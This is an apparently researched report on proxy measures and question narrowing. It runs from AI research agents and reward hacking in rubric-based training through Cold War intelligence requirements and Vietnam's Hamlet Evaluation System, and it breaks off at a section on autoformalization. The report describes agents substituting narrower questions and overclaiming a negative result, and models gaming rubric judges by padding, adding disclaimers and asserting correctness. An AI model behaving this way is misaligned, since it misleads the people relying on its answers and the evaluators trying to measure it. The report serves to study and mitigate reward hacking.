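Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed agents narrowing a question over several days. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers from the original projects graded the results.

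One agent investigated how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have shifted. It tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The other agent, which was studying the personas that language models adopt, had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its reviewer, David Africa, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and claimed less instead of rethinking their experiments. The human reviewers rejected both papers.

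The agents didn't hide any of this. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant sign that agents misrepresented results to get a better grade. The rules also required a paper and didn't let agents give up, which may have pushed the first agent towards a negative result. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the detector question also ended in a negative finding. The study can't show how often agents answer an easier question than the one asked, because it covered only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

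The detector paper still substitutes one question for another, even though anyone could see that its subject had changed. The agent tested whether six particular signals worked and presented the result as an answer to whether any signal could. Its own AI reviewer had objected that the failure of six signals "does not establish no advantage" for the approach in general. The agent could have reported the six failures and said that the original question was still open.

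## Optimizing for the parts that can be scored

Kirgis and colleagues' agents narrowed their questions during a single project. Training can make a model do this every time, because it reinforces whatever behavior earned a high score.

Suppose a developer grades an agent's reports on bus networks by whether they give the mayor's four statistics: boardings, punctuality, cost and complaints. At first the grades are fairly good evidence of quality. An agent that finds all four figures has probably looked into the network carefully, and may have noticed that the outlying estate lost its bus. When the developer then trains the agent on these grades, it learns to find the four figures quickly and to skip the estate, which never affected a grade. A perfect grade is now poor evidence of a good report, even though the checklist hasn't changed. Generating a hundred drafts and sending the mayor the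 one with the highest grade could have a similar effect without any training.

### What a list omits and what it rewards by accident

In social science, a *construct* is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as the quality of a report. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the distinction between a construct and its measurements as the core of measurement theory. In discussing AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure.

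A test can lack this validity in two ways. *Construct under-representation* means the test omits part of the construct, as the four statistics omit access to work. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as when a grader gives higher marks to reports in a confident tone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns similar ideas into a test for language models that grade answers. The verdict should change when someone edits an answer in a way that matters and stay the same otherwise.

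Both faults get worse when someone optimizes for the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something. This is now known as *Goodhart's law*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished:

- *Regressional:* the score and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck and other irrelevant things. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players, and not always good ones.
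- *Extremal:* the correlation holds for ordinary cases and breaks down at extremes. A few more figures may improve a one-page report, but hundreds more would make it unreadable.
- *Causal:* some feature accompanies quality without producing it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a grader learns to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.
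- *Adversarial:* somebody games the score. The models in *OPD Before RL* (2026) came close to this when they earned credit by asserting that their answers were correct. Their scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone. A model needn't plan this, since training will strengthen any trick that happens to work.

How much harm this does depends on how far the score and the goal can diverge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, where pushing the score too far is useless, from a strong version, where it damages the goal. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between score and goal determines which version applies. Harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

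### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, a language model acts as the judge and checks an answer against each criterion in a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write the criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and label them as essential, important, optional or pitfalls. A formula then turns the judge's verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

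$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here are three criteria for the mayor's question, applied to two invented reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes whether people on the estate can reach the business park by eight | 4 | yes | no |
| Gives the changes in boardings, punctuality, cost and complaints | 4 | no | yes |
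| Contradicts its own sources | −2 | no | no |

Report A scores $(4 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.6$ and report B scores $(0 + 4 + 2)/10 = 0.6$. The mayor needs report A, but both reports earn the same reward.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. If the four statistics are easier to find than the estate's timetable, training will probably produce more reports like B. The judge can make this worse. If report B mentions that the network "serves outlying areas" and the judge accepts this as meeting the first criterion, report B scores 1.0. Even a perfect judge would still give report A 0.6 if it had thirty pages of padding, because no criterion covers length.

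### When the judge gives credit wrongly

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward while moving away from what it was supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics. One version of the training used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on about 92% of both.

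To isolate errors by the judge, the researchers gave the panel the same answers and the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. Let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The share of new credit that the panel rejects is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

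With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model seemed to be learning mostly how to get credit it hadn't earned. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The team also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using only medicine and the weak judge, and the share rose about as much as it had for the small model.

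The panel can also be wrong, but it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error:

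- *Partial credit* (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some, such as a drug without its dose.
- *Reading between the lines* (34.6%): the answer never makes the required point, or omits the required reason, and the judge fills it in.
- *Loose matching* (29.4%): the answer mentions a related idea or the right general topic, and the judge accepts it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

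In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on content. They had a model delete everything that met a particular criterion from 1,000 answers, then asked the judges to grade the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge counts the criterion as met.

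One defence is to write narrower criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective criteria that each concern a single aspect of quality, because rewarding a bad answer often does more harm in training than failing to reward a good one. Narrower criteria should make a judge less likely to give credit to an answer that meets only part of a criterion. Even so, some models in the study's early experiments learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

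### When the rubric score rises and the answer gets worse

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

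The panel also rated both models on a seven-point scale without using the rubric. The last column shows the changes on HealthBench questions.

| | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
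| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training a model against a list of things to include produced answers that included more but were worse overall. This is a more serious version of the mayor's problem. The assistant's four bus statistics only failed to answer the question, whereas training the model to meet more criteria made its answers less relevant and accurate than before.

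Even without a rubric, the judges' comparison wasn't purely holistic, because their instructions listed the qualities in the table and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. This may have helped the original model, whose answers were much shorter. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with another small model, Qwen3-4B. When judges compared medical answers blind and without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and another in 94%. The judges in both studies were language models, so neither study shows what patients or doctors would prefer. Neither study trained a model that searches for sources.

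### Omissions or addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. In their medical rubrics, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easy to list facts that an answer should contain, but impossible to list every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model's largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer.

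Answers also became nearly three times as long. As the model met more presence criteria, its answers to a given question contained more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion that were false barely changed. So length may explain much of the loss of accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics, and they trained each version only once.

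*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria scores. With a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points by including easy extras. The study measured this incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

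The study then trained models with the same criteria combined in different ways. In this table, *coverage* means the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, which is narrower than coverage of a question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
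| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, while changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria scores causes some of the loss. But well over half of the loss remained, so omissions in the rubric could still account for much of it.

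Narrow criteria are easier to judge, but they can give credit to a partly wrong answer. If "names the drug and its dose" is split into two criteria, a model can earn points for naming the drug while getting the dose wrong.

### Four remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes **ProRubric**, a method that sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, and it loses them if it triggers the group's *failure clause*, such as "delays urgent care". In the mayor's example, one group could contain the estate question and the rule against contradicting sources, and the other the four statistics. Report A would then score 0.6 and report B 0.4. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model wrote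 5,300 and met both. On average, the ProRubric model still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, because the group scores are still added together and extra material can still earn points. A model trained to imitate example answers supplied with the same training data scored 66.3, higher than any of the rubric-trained models.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less predictable by removing a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no trick for satisfying one criterion works every time. A stronger judge that played no part in training scored the models on HealthBench's hard questions and on ResearchQA. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 30.1 on HealthBench with 50% dropout, compared with 28.2 without it, and 57.4 on ResearchQA, compared with 50.4. The ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from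 its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, and most results come from a single run.

Stopping at the right moment would have worked better than dropout in those runs, since even the ordinary model peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA. But the training judge's score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes little compute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the panel's score uses the same rubric, so the signal can't detect anything the rubric omits.

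*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find omissions in a rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which a rubric that checks only the name would miss. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. When the first model only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. Inventing City B to test the mayor's sub-questions is the same technique. But the first model starts from the question as typed, so it can't discover that the mayor cares about the estate.

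MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, revises the rubric during training. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content, and has evidence for that content. Only the lowest score counts. Irrelevance and padding also reduce the reward. Between training stages, a model rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the trained model keeps failing. A rewording must improve agreement with reference judges and preserve the original requirement. This guards against the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw in human graders, but it also prevents rewording from adding a requirement that was missing from the start.

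On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. The largest gain is a misleading measure of the method because that model reached 51.6% with GRPO and 72.0% with MetaRubric, but 70.8% with Dr. GRPO, another training algorithm. Retraining with only the final rubric recovered 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain on one benchmark and 20.7% on another, so a developer can't get most of the benefit by copying the finished rubric. Fan and Yoon trained each version once.

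These results don't show which method works best, because the studies used different models and benchmarks. The methods also address different faults, and a developer could combine several of them.

### The case for keeping rubrics

Rubrics make it possible to train on questions that have no answer key, and anyone can read them. Mahmoud and colleagues could find the imbalance between presence and absence because the criteria were written down; they would have missed it with a single overall score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also reports work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with answer checking for closed ones did better than either alone.

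Outside medicine, training on rubrics has often improved answers as a whole. In RubricArmor's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares complete answers, rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with simple machine-written rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Rubric length may explain part of the contrast with medicine. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged fewer than five criteria on one benchmark, while those that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged about 26, which gives a model far more easy points to earn.

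Holistic judgments can also be unreliable. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other judge preferred it in 90%. A developer using only one of them could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the choice of judge. In the same study, ProRubric's groups recovered 7.5 points of lost appropriateness in science, while giving the whole list one score recovered at most 3.2.

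A developer can also combine rubric scores with a reward based on holistic preferences. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) does this, and also balances the dimensions within a rubric so that a rising total can't hide a problem in one of them. In its tests on chat, science and medicine, this combination did better than training on a single kind of reward or adding the rewards together.

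## How intelligence services turn policymakers' concerns into requirements

Intelligence officers were turning vague concerns into checkable questions long before anyone scored an AI model against a rubric. A president may wonder whether an allied government will last, or a general may wonder what the enemy will do next, and someone eventually has to turn that concern into specific instructions, such as which road a drone crew should watch. An *intelligence requirement* is a stated need for information that an intelligence service has orders to meet. The services call the person who needs the information a consumer or customer, and this report calls that person the asker.

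### From a commander's decision to a road and an hour

US military doctrine bases intelligence requirements on commanders' decisions. According to *Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements*, an appendix to an older Army manual, staff officers play through each course of action their own side might take. They write a requirement for each decision they expect the commander to face, add requests from higher and lower units, and rank the list. The commander then receives the top-ranked requirements as proposed *priority intelligence requirements*.

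Priority intelligence requirements are often too broad to guide anyone's daily work, as the U.S. Army's *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* points out, so the staff break them down further. *Essential elements of information* are the most critical facts needed to answer a priority requirement. An *indicator* is something observable that would suggest an answer. Indicators are still too general to direct a search, so analysts use them to write *specific information requirements*. The U.S. Army article defines each of these as specifying information to collect within a particular time and place.

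Here is an invented chain for a commander who is defending a river with one brigade in reserve.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Send the reserve brigade to the northern crossing, or keep it in the centre |
| Priority intelligence requirement | Will the enemy cross in the north on Thursday? |
| Essential element of information | Where is the enemy's bridging equipment? |
| Indicator | Bridging trucks moving north |
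| Specific information requirement | Are there bridging trucks on the depot road between 6 p.m. on Tuesday and 6 a.m. on Wednesday? |

A drone crew can answer the last question without knowing the commander's plans. The staff also set a *latest time information is of value*. If the enemy could cross at 6 a.m. on Thursday and the brigade needs 12 hours to get there, an answer that arrives after 6 p.m. on Wednesday is useless.

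The chain doesn't have coverage. The enemy might hide the trucks, use another road, or send a few north as a decoy. But the answer can still be worth collecting. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 40% chance of a northern crossing, and that the crew would see trucks 80% of the time if one is coming and 10% of the time if not. Then

$$P(\text{crossing}\mid\text{trucks}) = \frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.1} \approx 0.84,$$
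$$P(\text{crossing}\mid\text{no trucks}) = \frac{0.4\times0.2}{0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.9} \approx 0.13.$$

If the commander would send the brigade north whenever the chance of a crossing was above 30%, seeing no trucks would reverse the decision. There would still be a 13% chance of a crossing, and somebody has to report that along with the answer, because a commander who hears only that no trucks were seen may conclude that no attack is coming.

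Tying every requirement to a decision keeps idle questions off the list, but it can also exclude too much, because people can't request information for a decision they don't yet know is coming. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on commanders' information requirements, requirements that serve only prearranged, time-sensitive decisions are often too narrow for higher commanders, who also need to understand the situation.

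*Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (2020), a reader's notes on the Joint Staff's guidance, records two more rules. Answers should include enough context to give the commander understanding, not just "isolated bits of information". The staff should also review the requirements periodically, because the mission and its surroundings change. The notes quote one former commander who saw the requirements more as "a philosophy of command and feedback" than as a fixed set of reporting requirements.

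The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Priority Intelligence Requirements (PIRs)* (2022) notes that many intelligence officers struggle to use priority requirements to collect information and inform decisions. The U.S. Army article suggests that one reason is that Army doctrine concentrates on managing collection and gives much less guidance to the officers who analyse and combine reports. Those officers are probably the best placed to notice when a set of answers, taken together, doesn't answer the commander's question.

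Civilian agencies use the same approach. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes guidance for staff at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance lists what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, using terms common in military and intelligence planning.

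### Priorities and standards for a whole government

US intelligence agencies serve the president, the cabinet and many departments at once, and they rank these customers' needs in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The framework dates from a directive that President George W. Bush signed in February 2003, according to an internal newsletter that The Intercept published as *NIPF–What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2018). It guides spending as well as collection. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence.

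The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The latest version in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the directives that have become public, dates from January 2021. The president and the national security adviser set the top priorities, and cabinet secretaries contribute their own. Senior experts settle competing recommendations within each topic, and only the director of national intelligence can change the result. Agencies attach common codes to their collection requirements and analysis programmes so that officials can trace the work back to a priority.

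Each year the director reports to the president on how well the agencies have responded. Much of the evidence comes from a central library of the agencies' reports and analyses. The library can show how much the agencies wrote about a topic, but even a hundred reports filed under the right code may not answer a secretary's question. The directive partly addresses this by having officials also seek the secretaries' views for the evaluation.

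Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the finished analysis. ODNI has since made technical amendments, one of which requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. Four of the directive's demands bear directly on whether an answer fits the question:

- *Relevance:* analysis should address issues that matter to the customer and explain the implications, for example by describing threats or opportunities for action.
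- *Timeliness:* it should arrive while the customer can still act on it, so analysts have to keep track of customers' activities and schedules.
- *A main message:* if a report contains several judgments, its main message should draw on them collectively.
- *Difficult judgments:* analysts shouldn't avoid a hard judgment that would be useful to the customer just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

The last rule forbids a common kind of proxy question. For example, an analyst who can't tell whether a government will fall might instead report how many people attended last week's protests.

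The directive requires analysts to use "likely" only for a chance of 55–80%, but it sets no such scale for "relevant". Reviewers grade reports against the directive's standards, much as a judge model uses a rubric, but the directive doesn't require them to ask the customer whether a report was relevant. A reviewer who knows the customer well can probably tell, but other reviewers may give a report a good grade for relevance to a need they have guessed.

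### Colby's Key Intelligence Questions

William Colby, who became director of central intelligence in 1973, tried to direct the agencies with a short list of questions. According to the letters collected in the CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974* (1974), the questions would be the main near-term guide to collecting and analysing national intelligence. Officials would then evaluate how much each part of the intelligence community contributed to the answers, and the results would influence future budgets. Colby thought two problems had long hindered better intelligence: the agencies made decisions about money separately from decisions about substance, and they had no system for evaluating performance.

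Each question had to identify a problem of major current importance to policymakers and provide a basis for measuring how effectively the intelligence agencies worked. These two criteria can conflict, as rigor and relevance do in forecasting tournaments. A government may care most about a rival's intentions but find it easier to judge whether its agencies have counted the rival's missiles.

Colby sent out a draft of the list in October 1973 and received so many suggestions that adopting them all would have changed its character. The January 1974 version had fewer questions than the draft, although 23 were new and Colby had revised 38 others. The additions included questions on the law of the sea and nuclear proliferation.

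Colby's letters also record some of what he left off the list. The military had proposed a question about US personnel still missing in Southeast Asia. Colby agreed that this was important but considered it a continuing responsibility, like warning problems, which the list didn't cover either. He also left out a section on Africa, partly to keep the list short and partly because the State Department's African topics had low ratings in a longer list of priorities.

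Both decisions are reasonable for a list that guides attention for a year. They are riskier once budgets depend on the list, because an agency then gets no credit in its evaluation for work on missing personnel. Colby took a useful precaution by giving all the comments to the senior officers responsible for particular regions and subjects, so that they could see what others had wanted to add. An AI assistant could similarly include a "Left out" list of the sub-questions it considered and dropped. The mayor would then be more likely to notice that the question about the estate was missing.

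A committee of the National Security Council was supposed to approve the list. In a March memorandum also titled *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*, Colby (1974) told the members that the schedule of their chairman, Henry Kissinger, would probably prevent a meeting, and asked them to send their agreement and comments in writing. More than half the fiscal year had passed before the list was ready, so Colby had already started the evaluation without waiting for their replies, and called it a "shakedown cruise". According to an internal note, Colby's staff had worded the request to steer comments towards the next year's list.

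The policymakers had therefore not endorsed the final list. They had commented on the draft, and Colby had changed it substantially in response, but they never met to argue about which questions should go on a list that had room for only some of them. The evaluation could show how well the agencies answered Colby's questions, but not whether Kissinger wanted the answers.

The Church Committee, which investigated US intelligence for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, found that the questions had only limited success. Some agencies cited them to justify operations and budgets but didn't appear to change their programmes to answer them. A broad question makes this easy, since an agency can usually connect it to work already under way.

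### The Hamlet Evaluation System

During the Vietnam War, US officials wanted to know whether *pacification* was succeeding. Pacification meant trying to root out the insurgents' organization in the South Vietnamese countryside and win support for the government. In January 1967, the US mission introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System at the request of the secretary of defense. Every month, each American district adviser rated every hamlet in the district. Province advisers reviewed the ratings, and staff in Saigon entered them into a computer.

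The worksheet covered 35 topics. The security indicators included enemy attacks, the insurgents' political activity and the hamlet's plans for its own defence. The development indicators included medical care, schools, public works and how the government responded to villagers' hopes. Grades ran from A, for a completely pacified hamlet, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control.

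The Army paid for a field test of the system within months. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, Saigon University students also interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials, without telling them about the American half of the study. The researchers turned the villagers' and officials' answers into two sets of ratings on the same scale, then made a third set by judging which group's account to use. This table shows how closely each set correlated with the advisers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

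| | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' own ratings | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not available | not available |

Villagers didn't know enough for the researchers to compare their views on security and development separately. Their overall ratings were within one letter grade of the adviser's in 68.9% of hamlets, only slightly more than the 66.8% that Pool and colleagues calculated would occur by chance.

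A correlation of 0.07 doesn't prove that the advisers were wrong. The villagers' ratings were unreliable too, since they came from a few interviews per hamlet and covered fewer than half of the topics. Hamlets in the two worst categories were also too dangerous for the interviewers to enter. Leaving out the extremes usually lowers a correlation, so it might have been higher across the whole country.

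But the chiefs' ratings weren't fully independent of the advisers'. Three-quarters of the advisers named district chiefs as a source for their ratings, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs. If a chief misled both the adviser and the interviewer, the two ratings would agree and both would be wrong. This makes the 0.35 and the 0.53 less reassuring than they look.

Advisers also had the least direct knowledge of insecure districts, where they needed it most. Of the 11 advisers in districts they considered insecure, 7 had visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with 3 of 14 in districts they considered secure. Advisers relied on personal observation more than any other source, so with fewer visits, the ratings of dangerous hamlets probably depended more on what other people told them.

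Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and for areas down to the district, but that single indicators in single hamlets were too unreliable to use with confidence. For the larger areas, they argue that the average ratings of advisers and researchers were within one letter grade of each other in 20 of the 28 districts. In seven of the other eight, though, the adviser was more optimistic. Averaging many hamlets removes random errors but not errors in the same direction. The researchers replied that a constant difference in the starting level doesn't affect trends. That is correct, but one round of interviews can't establish that the difference is constant.

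They also said that they had tested *reliability* (whether different observers give similar ratings), not validity. They thought nobody could prove validity, because there was no independent measure of pacification to compare the ratings with. The study therefore supports the claim that advisers and others saw roughly the same level of security, but it provides little evidence about whether these measures of security and development together captured what the secretary of defense wanted to know.

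Some of the study's recommendations concern gaps in that larger question. The guidelines didn't let advisers record the effects of private groups that the government didn't sponsor, so a hamlet's grade could stay the same after such a group opened a clinic there. Advisers might also change a hamlet's rating because they had learned more about it, even though the hamlet hadn't changed. Pool and colleagues suggested marking these changes with an asterisk so that officials in Saigon wouldn't mistake them for progress in the war.

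The study looked for signs that advisers were exaggerating to impress their superiors and found none, as ratings didn't drift upwards over an adviser's tour. But the evidence came from the system's first year, before the system had much time to affect anyone's career. The study still recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, which was a sensible defence against Goodhart's law.

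Officials later replaced the original version of the Hamlet Evaluation System. The National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System Files (HAMLA), 1967-1969* (2023) lists separate files for a 1970 version and a 1971 version, which ran until 1974. The new versions relied less on advisers' own grades. Instead, advisers answered more specific questions with fixed answers, and a computer calculated the scores. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a website about the software, lists a program called "Bayesian Score" among the software's parts.

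Specific questions, such as whether enemy soldiers entered a hamlet last month, probably made the answers more consistent. But someone still had to decide how much each answer should count towards the score. A month without enemy soldiers might mean that the government had won the villagers over, that the insurgents were weak, or that they were waiting. Moving the judgment from the adviser to the scoring program made it more uniform, but also harder for an adviser who knew the hamlet to correct.

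### Quiet villages and the outcome of the war

The scores became one of the main ways of describing the war. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes the hamlet ratings and the estimates of enemy strength as the two systems that policymakers and generals built to measure progress. By 1970, US officials believed that 93% of the rural population lived in "relatively secure" villages.

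Many observers also thought the countryside had become safer. *Implementing the Village System* quotes Allan Goodman, an experienced observer, who in 1971 called the increase in rural security the most dramatic event of the decade so far. Goodman recalled that in the 1960s people had debated how to measure the little security that existed. Defenders of the ratings can therefore argue that the ratings recorded a real change that people there could see.

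Critics have called this progress an illusion, and historians still disagree about how strong the South Vietnamese government was in its last years. *The Conundrum of Pacification* disputes the claim that the guerrillas had been defeated, but finds the record more nuanced than the insurgents' sympathizers acknowledge.

The outcome of the war doesn't show whether the ratings were accurate. North Vietnam won in 1975 with a conventional offensive by regular army divisions, which could have succeeded no matter how quiet the villages were. An adviser who gave a hamlet a B in 1971 may have been right about it. The error would have been to treat the average of thousands of such grades as an answer to whether South Vietnam could survive, because that also depended on North Vietnam's army and on how long American support would last, neither of which a hamlet adviser could observe.

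### What an AI assistant could borrow

The easiest practice for an assistant to copy is writing beside each sub-question the decision it informs and the deadline. In the mayor's plan, the entry for the early bus might read, "Needed to choose between keeping the network and restoring the old bus; no use after the budget vote on 1 March." The assistant would have trouble naming a decision that any of the four original statistics could settle, so they would look odd in the plan. If the assistant guessed a decision wrong, the mayor could also correct it immediately.

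An assistant can ask the mayor a question in seconds, and ask again when an early finding changes its understanding of the problem. That is a large advantage over Colby, who spent more than four months collecting comments and still couldn't get a meeting with Kissinger. Misunderstandings are also usually easier to correct, because an assistant can discard an hour of searching, while a staff officer who misunderstands a general may have to send out another patrol.

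But the Treasury, the Navy and the State Department also read Colby's draft, and each had its own reasons to object to what was missing. Most assistants' plans don't get that kind of review. A mayor who types a question into a chatbot is usually the plan's only reviewer, and may not open it at all. Developers could have a second model raise objections on behalf of people the plan affects, such as residents without cars or drivers on the night route. That model would have to guess what those people want, and might miss the same things as the first.

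The asterisk that Pool and colleagues proposed would be useful in any report that an assistant updates regularly. If the assistant changes its rating of the estate's access to jobs from "good" to "poor", the mayor needs to know whether a bus has stopped running or the assistant has only now found that the bus never arrived before eight.

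## Tests of whether the meaning survived

A plan can list a decision and a deadline beside every sub-question and still leave out what the mayor wanted to know. Researchers have measured this kind of loss most exactly in mathematics, where language models translate English statements into a formal language that a computer can check, a task called *autoformalization*. Theorems have much more definite meanings than "Is the new bus network working?", so experts can often agree on whether a translation is faithful, and software can sometimes settle the matter with a proof.

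### Valid statements of the wrong theorem

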